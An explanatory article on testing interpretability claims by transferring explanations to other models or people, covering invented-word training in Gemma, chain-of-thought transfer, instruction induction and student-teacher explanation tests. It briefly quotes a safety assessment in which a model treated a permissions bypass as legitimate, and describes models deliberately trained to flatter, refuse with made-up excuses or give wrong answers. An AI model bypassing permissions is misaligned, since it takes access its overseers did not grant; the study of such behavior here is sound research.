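# Testing interpretability claims by whether they transfer behavior to another system

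## What is being tested, and the four ways to test it

Interpretability research tries to explain what AI systems do and why. A researcher may claim that a chatbot gives one-sentence answers whenever a certain word appears in the request, that a coding mistake comes from misleading names in the code, or that some pattern of numbers inside a model represents Texas. Such claims are hard to check because, for most AI systems, nobody knows the true explanation to compare them with. One way to test a claim is to give the explanation to a second system, either another model or a person, and see whether the described behavior appears there.

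### Language models and their activations

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, and adds one of the likely ones to the end. It then repeats the computation on the longer passage, so a one-page chatbot reply takes several hundred rounds. The computation passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a separate long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token in the passage.

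Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compares activations to neural activity in the brain and describes them as encoding the thoughts of Claude, the company's model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call that description a matter of debate. The dispute is about how to interpret the activations, not about their numerical values.

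No programmer chooses these numbers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Hase (2024), in *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, grants that the weights are in a limited sense a complete explanation of the model, but they don't help a person predict when it will succeed or fail. A useful explanation has to be far shorter than the thing it explains, and shortening it can introduce errors.

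### Three kinds of claim

The simplest claims describe behavior. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They added the word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers representing it, leaving every existing weight unchanged, until a request for "a [new word] answer" drew a single-sentence reply. The claim "with this word in the request, it answers in one sentence" can be tested without a theory of the model's insides, by asking new questions and counting the sentences in the replies. Gemma's default answers to this kind of question averaged 42.9 sentences. With the new word, its answers to 100 questions not used in training averaged about two.

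A claim about causes in the input needs an experiment. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced an error by Gemma-3-27B, a larger relative of the same model, to the names of two parameters. The model had to explain code containing a function whose parameters were named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, which is roughly what a reader would guess from the names alone, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named a and b instead, the error occurred once in 30. Names such as upper and lower also caused the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. Collecting more wrong answers could not have shown that the names were the cause, because those answers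 would also fit the explanation that Gemma is bad at reading random-number functions.

Claims about internal mechanism concern the steps between input and output. Šekrst and Geld discuss a well-known experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answered Austin. The proposed mechanism was that the model first represents Texas and reaches the capital from there. When the experimenters suppressed the internal feature associated with Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld regard an explanation as faithful if the internal state does the job that the explanation assigns to it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the behavior, and a fluent, plausible explanation can lack it entirely.

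Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish another. The renaming experiment shows that the parameter names matter. It does not show whether Gemma skips the arithmetic or does it and then overrides the result, and Karvonen and colleagues expressly limit their explanations to behavior. In practice, one statement can involve more than one kind of claim. Karvonen and colleagues cite a line from a recent safety assessment, "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", which appears to describe an internal state. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed the matter differently, which is a causal claim. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for claims that are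 falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The tests that follow are different ways to try to falsify a claim.

### Four tests on one case

After training the invented word, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. One was "lack", which seemed to them to have little to do with brevity. They replaced the invented word in the prompt with "lack", asking for "a lack answer", and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They then gave the same prompt to Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, which had not been trained on the invented word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

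This is a transfer test. The model whose behavior or internal state is at issue is the source system, here Gemma responding to the invented word. The recipient is the second system, model or person, that gets the explanation; in the first of the two trials it was simply Gemma again, without the word. The explanation passes if the recipient reproduces the described behavior. Hewitt and colleagues call their version plug-in evaluation, because a description takes the place in the prompt of the thing it describes. A pass comes in degrees, which they express as the gap closed:

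gap closed = (recipient's score − default score) / (target score − default score)

The examples that taught Gemma the word averaged 1.2 sentences, so that is the target. For "lack" in Gemma, the formula gives (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%. If the description had no effect on the recipient, the score would be zero.

Ablation means removing or neutralizing an internal component to see what the model loses. A researcher who suspected that certain units inside Gemma carry the instruction to be brief would set them to zero, keep the invented word in the prompt, and check whether the forty-sentence answers came back. Activation patching is a gentler variant that replaces an activation with one from another run, such as a run without the word. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried something close to ablation on models that summarize sentences,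 multiplying selected units in an early layer instead of deleting them. Negative factors made the summaries longer and positive factors made them shorter, though the shortening appeared only when the prompt already specified the lengths in detail.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior in a chosen way. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that tracks how many tokens remain in the answer. On school mathematics problems, answers grew longer as they added more of this direction at one layer, and shorter when they subtracted it. The corresponding test for Gemma would be to find a direction for brevity and see whether adding it produces one-sentence answers without a special word in the prompt.

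In a prediction test, an observer uses the explanation to predict the source system's outputs. For example, someone who knows that the invented word means "answer in one sentence" sees a new question containing it and estimates the length of Gemma's reply. The explanation passes if such estimates are more accurate than those of an observer without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should let an observer learn how the model decides, and therefore predict it better on related inputs. Testing on inputs other than the one explained matters because, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) objects, many explanations directly reveal the output they are meant to explain, which makes predicting that output trivial. The explanation "Gemma's reply to this question is one sentence long" would perfectly predict the length of that reply but wouldn't help an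 observer predict the next one.

The tests differ in where the evidence comes from. In ablation, patching and steering, researchers change the source system and observe what it does. A prediction test leaves the source system unchanged but compares the predictions with its actual outputs. Once someone has written the explanation and set the target, a transfer test can run without the source system, which makes it convenient but also makes its results hard to interpret.

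### Acting, forecasting and rebuilding

One way a recipient can use an explanation is to act like the source system, as Gemini had to in the "lack" experiment. *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?* describes the same type of test, but the explanation is a chain of thought, the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer. The experimenters delete any explicit statement of the answer from one model's chain of thought, give the rest to a second model, and check whether the second model reaches the same conclusion as the first.

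Forecasting a system's behavior is a different task from reproducing it, and being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other. A person can predict that a strong chess program will win without being able to play like it. Conversely, two Google models shorten their answers when given the word "lack", but a person who learned only that the invented word means "lack" would have little reason to forecast shorter answers. How good the explanation is therefore depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

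The remaining task is to rebuild the source system's internal state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models: one turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic counts a description as good if the second model, given only the text, recovers an activation close to the original. Neither model has to behave like the source system or predict it. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an internal state without explaining it. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. In an idealized case where the second model recovers only Texas, both would score the same, but only the first explains how Texas came up in a question about Dallas.

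### Where the tests come from

The prediction test grew out of a stricter idea, which Lipton (2016) called simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By this standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, because even a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) can grow so deep that a compact neural network would be easier to follow. No one could work through a modern language model by hand.

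Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, applied the test to explanations instead of models. They listed three experiments with human subjects. In one, people choose the better of two explanations. The other two ask people to simulate the model. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, correct or not. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. "Simulatability" now commonly has this later sense, which is the same as the prediction test, and the observer is often a model.

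A forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, proposed a variant between prediction and transfer. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, loses access to all information about it, and must then run it with a pen and blank paper. A person can't memorize millions of weights, so anyone who succeeds must have learned the procedure itself.

The idea that knowledge can be tested by teaching it is older. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces it to Donald Michie, who in 1988 divided machine learning into three grades. A weak learner improves its predictions from data, and a strong learner also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and their own performance measurably improves. Michie's last grade is a transfer test with a human recipient. Measuring the improvement matters because Lun Ai (2020),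 in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reports that some machine-learned theories of simple two-person games left people playing significantly worse than people who had learned unaided. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, treats a concept as a unit of knowledge that another agent can learn and use to solve a task.

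Michie asked whether the pupil had learned something useful, but interpretability researchers want to learn about the teacher, which here is the source system. If a claim describes the source's behavior, seeing that behavior in the recipient may show a good deal about the source. For example, Gemini's shorter answers are evidence that "lack" captures part of what the invented word does to Gemma. Supporting a claim about causes or mechanism takes a further step, because the recipient can produce the same short answer through a different process, and we can't identify the process from the answer's length.

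## Putting the explanation in another model's prompt

The easiest transfer test to run puts the explanation in another model's prompt. The recipient's weights don't change, so any change in its behavior comes from the added explanation. Hewitt and colleagues worked out this kind of test in detail. Their invented words suit it well because the experimenters decide in advance what each word should do.

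### Teaching a frozen model a word

A language model first looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues add one new embedding and freeze everything else. The new embedding starts as a copy of an existing word's embedding. They chose existing words unrelated to the intended behavior, using "accurate" for the three new words meant to change the length of answers and "single" for four others.

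A stronger model then writes the example answers. For one word it was told to answer in a single sentence, and for another to give a factually wrong or fatally flawed answer. Each training example combines a question, the request "Give me a [new word] answer", the stronger model's reply and Gemma's ordinary reply. Training adjusts the new word's embedding to raise the probability of the stronger model's reply, both relative to Gemma's ordinary reply and above its starting value. Each word has 2,100 examples, from 700 questions with three sampled replies each. Hewitt and colleagues call the method neologism learning.

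The next step was to ask Gemma what the word means. Because the model was frozen and was given no description of the word during training, its answer has to come from how the original network processes one unfamiliar vector. The experimenters requested synonyms and also used a questionnaire of twelve prompts, such as a request to describe what [new word] responses are, with the opening of the reply already filled in so that Gemma could not avoid the question. They gave the twelve answers to Gemini-2.5-Flash, along with Gemma's answers to nearly the same questions without the word, and had it condense them into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such self-descriptions may be hallucinated or have nothing to do with the word, so they check them with plug-in evaluation.

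### How well the descriptions work

The experiment used 100 new questions to measure the gap closed for each behavior, first with the invented word in the prompt, then with the long description in its place, and then with a single synonym.

| Intended behavior | Default | Target | Invented word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% | 24% |
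| Short answers (words) | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery (rated 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal (rated 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers (rated 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long description did almost as well as the word it describes. The figure for synonyms is inflated because it is based on the best of several candidates, chosen after all of them were scored. The synonym Gemma offered most often closed only 25% of the gap on average.

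The formula compares the recipient with the training examples, but the description is supposed to explain the word's effect on Gemma, which can differ from those examples. For long answers, the word got Gemma only to 1,046 words, far short of the target, and the description got it to 1,061. The 39% measured against the target therefore looks like a failure, even though the description almost exactly matched the word's effect.

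The description of the "like" word was the weakest by either standard. "Like" made up 9.3% of Gemma's text with the word itself in the prompt and 3.1% with the description. Gemma proposed the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. All of these mean roughly the same as "single", whose embedding was the starting point for training. The same seems to have happened with the word for short answers, which started from "accurate" and for which Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. In both cases, Gemma may have been describing the starting word rather than what training added. Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so the 36% closed by "exact" is weak evidence that Gemma had identified the word's effect.

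The long description of the "like" word mentions frequent fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini added this because Gemma often used "like" in its questionnaire answers. The questionnaire prompts contained the invented word, so the answers displayed the behavior as well as describing it. Flattery may be a similar case. One of Gemma's answers falsely described flattery responses as "almost robotic" and overly formal, while others praised the reader's brilliant curiosity. Gemini's summary included a warm compliment as part of the behavior, and it closed the whole gap. If Gemini used these examples of the behavior, the 83% average partly reflects Gemini's skill at describing behavior it has seen. That doesn't make the descriptions worse, but it weakens the claim that Gemma can report what it has learned.

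### The right score for the wrong behavior

The highest score in the table belongs to a description that is plainly inaccurate. Gemini-2.5-Pro rated how wrong each answer was on a scale from 1 to 10. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 1.3, the training examples 7.6, and answers produced with the description 9.3:

gap closed = (9.3 − 1.3) / (7.6 − 1.3) = 127%

The description calls for answers that are "a single, randomly selected word" or a random string of characters, and it forbids complete sentences. The training examples were meant to be factual errors. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, an answer in the style of the training examples would be "Sydney", while an answer that follows the description might be "purple". A judge who rates only wrongness will give both a high score. But someone using the description to watch for this behavior would look for gibberish and miss fluent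 false answers like "Sydney".

The description of the refusal word has the same defect. The stronger model's instruction was to refuse and make up an excuse. Gemini's summary describes a rigid, procedural manner, truncated phrases and odd symbols, with no mention of refusing or excuses. It still closes 76% of the gap, presumably because a reply of fragments and symbols doesn't answer the question either.

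Scores above 100% also raise the average. Capping every score at 100% lowers the average for long descriptions from 83% to 78%. But the description of the wrong-answer word would then count as perfect, so capping doesn't solve the underlying problem. Measuring more than one property of the answers would help. Hewitt and colleagues did this for a separate set of five more complex behaviors, such as working references to islands into an answer. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for showing the behavior, for fluency and for following the user's instructions. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A random string would probably fail this test, but they applied it only to the invented words, not to descriptions of them.

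### Synonyms that work only on machines

When asked for ten synonyms of the invented word, Gemma first said that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Its list included "lack", "absence", "negation", "zero" and "void". Gemma had confabulated the etymology, since the experimenters had made the word up, but "lack" still produced clearly terse answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and added "Repeat."

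Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms, which look odd or unrelated to people but reliably cause the behavior in models. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. An explanation that uses a machine-only synonym can pass a transfer test even though a person learns almost nothing from it.

A phrase can also make sense to people but fail to have the expected effect on the model. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the long-answer word, and most people would accept it. But when the experimenters asked for "a detailed answer", the replies got slightly shorter, from 778 words to 733. Perhaps Gemma already treats its ordinary answers as detailed. A prompt test therefore measures a phrase's effect on a particular model, which is only loosely related to whether the phrase is a good explanation for people.

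Most of these trials prompted Gemma itself, so a quirk specific to Gemma could have produced the scores. The "lack" result is stronger because the word also shortened Gemini's answers. However, that trial was informal, and because both models come from Google, it is unclear whether "lack" would shorten the answers of another company's model.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

People often read a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. A plug-in test is easy to run on a chain of thought because a model's final answer builds on whatever text is in the space reserved for its reasoning. In *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?* (January 2026), Koyena Pal, David Bau and Chandan Singh filled that space with text from other models.

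The experiments used five openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two sets of 100 problems. In the medical set, MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's notes and computes a clinical value. In the other set, it sees five input-output pairs and has to state the rule that connects them. OpenAI's o4-mini deleted the stated answers from the reasoning.

The main measure was agreement, or how often two of the five models give the same answer when both receive the same reasoning. Agreement rose from 25% to 66% on the medical problems and from 54% to 62% on the rule-finding problems.

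The 62% came from reasoning that three models assembled sentence by sentence. Two proposed short candidates for the next sentence, and the third picked the one that was most likely under its own predictions. Texts assembled this way also produced the highest agreement on the medical problems. This is a success for Pal, Bau and Singh, who want explanations free of one model's idiosyncrasies. But it is an awkward test of an interpretability claim, because the text has no single source system to explain.

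Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. This is better evidence that the text matters than agreement on right answers, which two competent models can reach independently. The accuracy figures for the medical problems also suggest that the text matters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the problems right with no written reasoning, but only 24% with reasoning from the smallest of the five models. The smallest model improved from 10% to 34% when it received reasoning from QwQ-32B, one of the two largest.

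Deleting the stated answers was necessary, at least for the weakest recipient. The smallest model got 39% of the medical problems right with GPT-OSS-20B's complete reasoning but only 26% with the answers deleted, so 13 of the 29 points it gained over having no reasoning depended on reading the answer. Even without the answer, a worked calculation may leave the recipient little to do. If the text has reached "70 kg divided by 3.06", the recipient only has to divide.

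Pal, Bau and Singh also tested how reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, changes a model's reasoning. They trained two small models on the medical problems and gave the same five recipients each model's reasoning from before and after training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, agreement among the recipients' answers from 25% to 46%, and the recipients' accuracy from 25% to 44%. For a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but the recipients' accuracy stayed at about 30%.

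In a smaller study, fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare read chains of thought for medical problems. They ranked them and rated how clear they were, how easy they were to follow, and how confident the reader felt of having understood. Texts that produced more agreement among models received higher ratings, and agreement correlated with the ratings more closely than accuracy did. However, the correlation rests on only four points, one for each way of producing the text. The study also did not test transfer, because participants judged the explanations without using them to solve problems. Many lacked the medical expertise to do so. Their reported confidence is weak evidence that they understood the explanations.

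### Explaining the model or solving the problem

A correct worked solution will lead most competent readers to the same answer, however the writer reached it. Suppose a model recognizes a familiar problem, recalls the answer, and then writes out a textbook derivation. A second model that reads the derivation will arrive at the same answer, so the explanation will pass the test even though the derivation played no part in producing the first model's answer. Pal, Bau and Singh distinguish generalization across models from faithfulness, and claim only generalization.

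In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut one model's reasoning off at successively later points and gave each fragment to a second model. The second model had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other. They found that transfer can succeed because the second model extracts an answer already in the text, builds on the text with its own reasoning, or relies mostly on its own competence. None of these processes requires the text to describe accurately how the first model worked.

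Results for pairs of models suggest that transfer also depends on the match between writer and reader, not only on how well the text explains the writer. *CoT-X* (2025), which tested 64 pairings, reports that reasoning transfers more reliably within a family of models than between families. It also found that reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 helped models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family more than their reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1. At least three of the five models that Pal, Bau and Singh tested derive from Qwen, so some of the agreement they measured may reflect shared tendencies. They acknowledge that a bias common to the models could make the test misleading.

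Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning also affects the source system's own answers. On the medical problems, a model's answers after its default reasoning and after a randomly sampled version matched only between 20% and about 50% of the time. Different models reading the same text agreed more often. This fits the idea that the answer depends more on the text than on which model reads it. But a random difference early on could change both the wording and the answer, so proof would require editing the reasoning inside the source system and observing its answer. An observer can also try to predict the source's answers from its reasoning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that Hong and Roth found written rationales more helpful for this than verbal lists of influential input features.

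How much a pass shows therefore depends heavily on what the explanation contains. "Answer in one sentence" doesn't contain the answer to any particular question, so a recipient that starts giving brief answers has taken on a general behavior from it. But a chain of thought is about one problem, and it can lead a recipient to the right answer just by supplying facts about that problem.

### Earlier versions of the test

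Researchers scored descriptions by having a model follow them before anyone applied the idea to invented words or chains of thought. In *Instruction Induction* (2022), Honovich, Shaham and colleagues showed a model five examples of a task, such as "cat" becoming "cats", and asked it to write the instruction behind them. They then gave the instruction, without the examples, to a model that had to perform the task on 100 new inputs, and called the resulting score execution accuracy. Pal, Bau and Singh took some of their rule-finding problems from the paper's tasks.

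Across 24 tasks, instructions written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow requests, scored 43.6, or 65.7% of the 66.4 scored by instructions people wrote. The original GPT-3 reached 9.8% of the human score. Testing instructions by having a model carry them out also had an advantage over comparing their wording with a reference text. GPT-3 often produced empty instructions such as "Write an output for every input", which earned some credit in the wording comparison for resembling an instruction but usually failed when a model tried to follow them.

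Honovich and colleagues then read the instructions and found that some had passed or failed for reasons that had little to do with their accuracy. InstructGPT's instruction for forming plurals was often to add an "s" to each word. This is wrong for many nouns, but the model carrying out the instruction frequently did not follow its wording and gave the correct plural, in one case turning "life" into "lives".

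When the task was to put sentences into the passive, InstructGPT nearly always wrote an instruction to swap the subject and the object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3 often wrote only "The friend wrote the following output:". Like "lack", this phrase doesn't describe the task in a way a person would recognize, but it happened to prompt the recipient model to rephrase sentences in the passive, so GPT-3's instructions scored higher.

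Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, applied the same approach to human judgments. AI developers often collect data by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A "constitution", in this context, is a list of written principles that a model follows when it makes such choices. Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from the choices to the principles. One model proposes principles that could account for individual choices, and software groups similar ones together. A model then tests each principle by applying it to the data, and the algorithm keeps those that reproduce the most choices. The aim is to find

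the list c of at most n principles that maximizes agreement(original choices, choices of model M given c)

The recipient, M, is part of the definition, so the best list for one model need not be the best for another.

The first experiment used artificial data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. A model given the recovered principles reproduced about 87% of the choices. Picking principles at random, without the testing step, lowered the figure to about 52%, close to chance, so the transfer test did help select better explanations.

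Real preferences are harder to use, because a model trained on human feedback already shares many of them. On one set of human choices, GPT-4o agreed strongly with the people before seeing any principles, and adding the principles did not help. A high score there would have been weak evidence for the principles, so such tests need a control for what the recipient already knows. To address this, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own and 66% when given principles derived from other examples.

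They also checked whether an explanation was specific to its source by deriving principles separately for two users of a public chatbot-comparison site who had different tastes. Each list helped a model reproduce the choices of the user it came from, but did not work well for the other user's. The data were only 9 choices for one user and 12 for the other, with none held back for testing. The comparison is still useful because generally sensible principles would have helped with both users.

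Findeis and colleagues do not claim to have found people's reasons. Quite different lists of principles can reproduce the same choices equally well, and annotators may never have considered a principle that fits their choices. Some of the lists for the unreversed data included a preference for wordy or redundant answers, which the annotators probably did not hold consciously. Such a preference is still useful to a developer who wants to know what a model might learn from the data.

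### When an accurate description fails

The reversed labels also produced a clear false negative. Findeis and colleagues gave the principles that worked for GPT-4o to an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did no better than random choice. Two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family could use one of the best lists of principles, with some loss in performance. If the experimenters had tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the recipient, they might have rejected a good explanation.

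A recipient can also fail by misinterpreting a description. When Honovich and colleagues showed InstructGPT pairs of opposites such as "won" and "lost", it usually described the task as "Reverse the input". A person might guess that this refers to the meaning, but the recipient reversed the letters.

How well a prompt transfers a behavior can depend heavily on the model that receives it. As an alternative to training a word, Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of each behavior into the prompt. For the overuse of "like", the examples closed 13% of the gap in Gemma and 140% in Gemini-2.5-Flash. The examples therefore contained enough information to convey the behavior, but Gemma made little use of it.

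Safety training can also interfere. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained models to behave as if they were paranoid. Each of the 1,000 training examples described an everyday situation, such as a neighbor looking at the house, and listed four possible reactions. The model had to output the number of a suspicious one. It was never trained to write paranoid text. On items from a paranoia questionnaire, the trained version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B put 92% of its probability on the paranoid options, while a version trained to choose healthy reactions put 15% on them. When Milano and Marocco asked the paranoid version whether people were trying to harm it, it wrote about a boss giving it the silent treatment and friends spreading rumors.

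"It acts paranoid" is a fair short description of that model. Milano and Marocco told the original Qwen model to "act paranoid". It did, but it interrupted the performance with refusals and notes that, as an AI, it wasn't really experiencing paranoia, and it often ended by urging the user to seek professional help. The trained model added no such disclaimers. Milano and Marocco were comparing two ways of simulating a disorder rather than testing an explanation, and they give examples of the difference without saying how often it occurred. But their comparison has the form of a transfer test, and the description fails it because the prompted model did not behave like the trained one.

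The description could still be accurate despite the failure. The original model had been trained to avoid harmful or disturbing output, and that training may have blocked behavior it could otherwise produce. The description may also have been too short, and "acts paranoid and never steps out of the role" might have passed. An experimenter could try the longer wording or a recipient with less safety training. They could also give the prompted model the same multiple-choice questionnaire, which leaves no room for a disclaimer. If it also chose the paranoid options, the disclaimers would seem to come from the recipient rather than from a flaw in the description.

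## Training a second model with the explanation

An explanation in a prompt helps only a recipient that already knows how to follow it. Some explanations, such as a film review with the words that influenced a model's verdict highlighted, are not instructions. Researchers can test these explanations by training the recipient with them and checking whether it then behaves more like the source system.

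### Learning with explanations, testing without them

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) developed this test for classifiers, which are models that choose a label for each input. They call the source system the teacher and the recipient the student. They compare the test to an applicant trying to predict a university's admission decisions from past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also gave its reasons, the applicant should predict new decisions better, and the improvement shows how informative the reasons were.

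Their main teacher was BERT-base, a small Google language model, which they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 93.5% of the time. One student learned from reviews with the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Another also saw, in each review, the 10% of words that an explanation method had picked out as most important to the teacher's label. Both students then labeled new reviews with no highlighting. The score is the gain in agreement:

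gain = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

Here A is the share of new inputs on which the student and the teacher give the same label. Predicting a classifier's label is the same task as producing it, so this is both a transfer test and a prediction test.

The student gets no explanations at test time because they could reveal the teacher's labels. For example, a useless method could highlight the start of every review the teacher labels positive and a later passage in every review it labels negative. A student given these highlights during the test could infer the label from their position and agree with the teacher perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues included such "trivial" highlights as a check. They also had to rule out an explanation that contains all the teacher's weights, so they allowed only human-readable formats and used some students with a different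 architecture.

The student also needs a way to learn from the highlights. One version of the training penalizes it when its attention, meaning how much weight it gives each word, doesn't match the highlights. The other gives it a second task of predicting which words are highlighted.

Pruthi and colleagues first used people as teachers to check that the test rewards good explanations. Annotators had labeled reviews and marked the passages that supported their labels. With 600 reviews, the attention penalty raised the student's agreement with the annotators from 75.5% to 81.5%, and the student did worse as the experimenters randomly erased more of the marks. On the second task, the penalty produced no gain with so few reviews.

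They then compared seven explanation methods on the BERT teacher, three of which are shown in the table. LIME removes words from a review and fits a simple model to the changes in the teacher's output. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes from blank to the actual review. The attention method uses the teacher's attention weights. The LSTM students are an older type of network.

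| Highlights in training | BERT student, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student with attention, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student without attention, second task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 68.0% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
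| Attention | 93.9% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

In the first two columns, the trivial highlights did considerable harm, as they should. In the last column, they beat LIME, and even random highlights added 4.7 points. Pruthi and colleagues mark neither gain as statistically significant, but the gains suggest that the second task can help a weak student whatever the highlights contain. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights.

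Another problem is that the teacher is nearly always right, so a student that gets better at judging film reviews will agree with it more often, even if the student has learned nothing about how this teacher decides. Highlighting "poorly acted" would help such a student whether or not the teacher relied on those words. The reviews the teacher gets wrong would help distinguish a student that has learned how the teacher decides from one that has only become more accurate, but they make up only about 6% of the reviews.

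### Explanations optimized for teaching

If an explanation's quality is measured by how much a student learns from it, a computer can search for the explanation that teaches best. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues did this in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), using highlights built from the teacher's attention heads, the separate attention patterns inside a network. Their review classifier had 48 heads, and the search adjusted the weight each head had in the highlights. After the student takes a training step using the current highlights, the procedure calculates how different head weights would have changed the student's match with the teacher on other inputs. It then uses the result to adjust the weights, leaving the teacher unchanged.

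Students trained on 500 reviews with the optimized explanations agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% with the best ready-made method and 81.7% without explanations. The advantage was much smaller for a classifier of photographs. With 9,000 images, students scored 86.0% with the optimized explanations, 85.9% with a plain average of all attention heads, and 85.2% without explanations.

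Optimizing explanations for the student's score is a good way to make teaching material, but it weakens the score as evidence about the teacher. A high score is mildly surprising when the explanation method was designed for another purpose, but after optimization it mostly shows that the search worked. The search may favor words that would teach any student to judge reviews, even if the teacher relied on different ones. Because the search can only reweight the teacher's own attention heads, the result keeps some connection to the teacher's computation. However, Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether attention is a faithful explanation.

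Fernandes and colleagues also found that the optimized highlights matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than the ready-made methods' highlights did. This makes the optimized highlights more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. They advise caution about judging explanations by this kind of score alone. A more demanding test would use students of a different type from the one used in the search, and inputs that the teacher gets wrong.

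### Different students, different verdicts

Pruthi and colleagues ranked the explanation methods separately for each combination of student and training method. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the rankings agreed at 0.52 on average. For one type of student, changing technical settings such as the learning rate hardly changed the rankings, which agreed at 0.95. The researchers recommend averaging results over varied students, training methods and amounts of data.

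Integrated gradients had helped the BERT students, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 reviews, it lowered students' agreement from 83.4% to 81.8%. Highlights from the last layer's attention lowered agreement by 0.8 points with 500 reviews but raised it by 6.6 points with 2,000, so testing only one of these amounts would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

Explanations usually help less as the data grow. When Pruthi and colleagues tested explanations of a question-answering model, the gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and zero with 16,000. With enough examples, the student can infer the behavior from the teacher's answers alone. A gain of zero may mean that an explanation is accurate but no longer needed.

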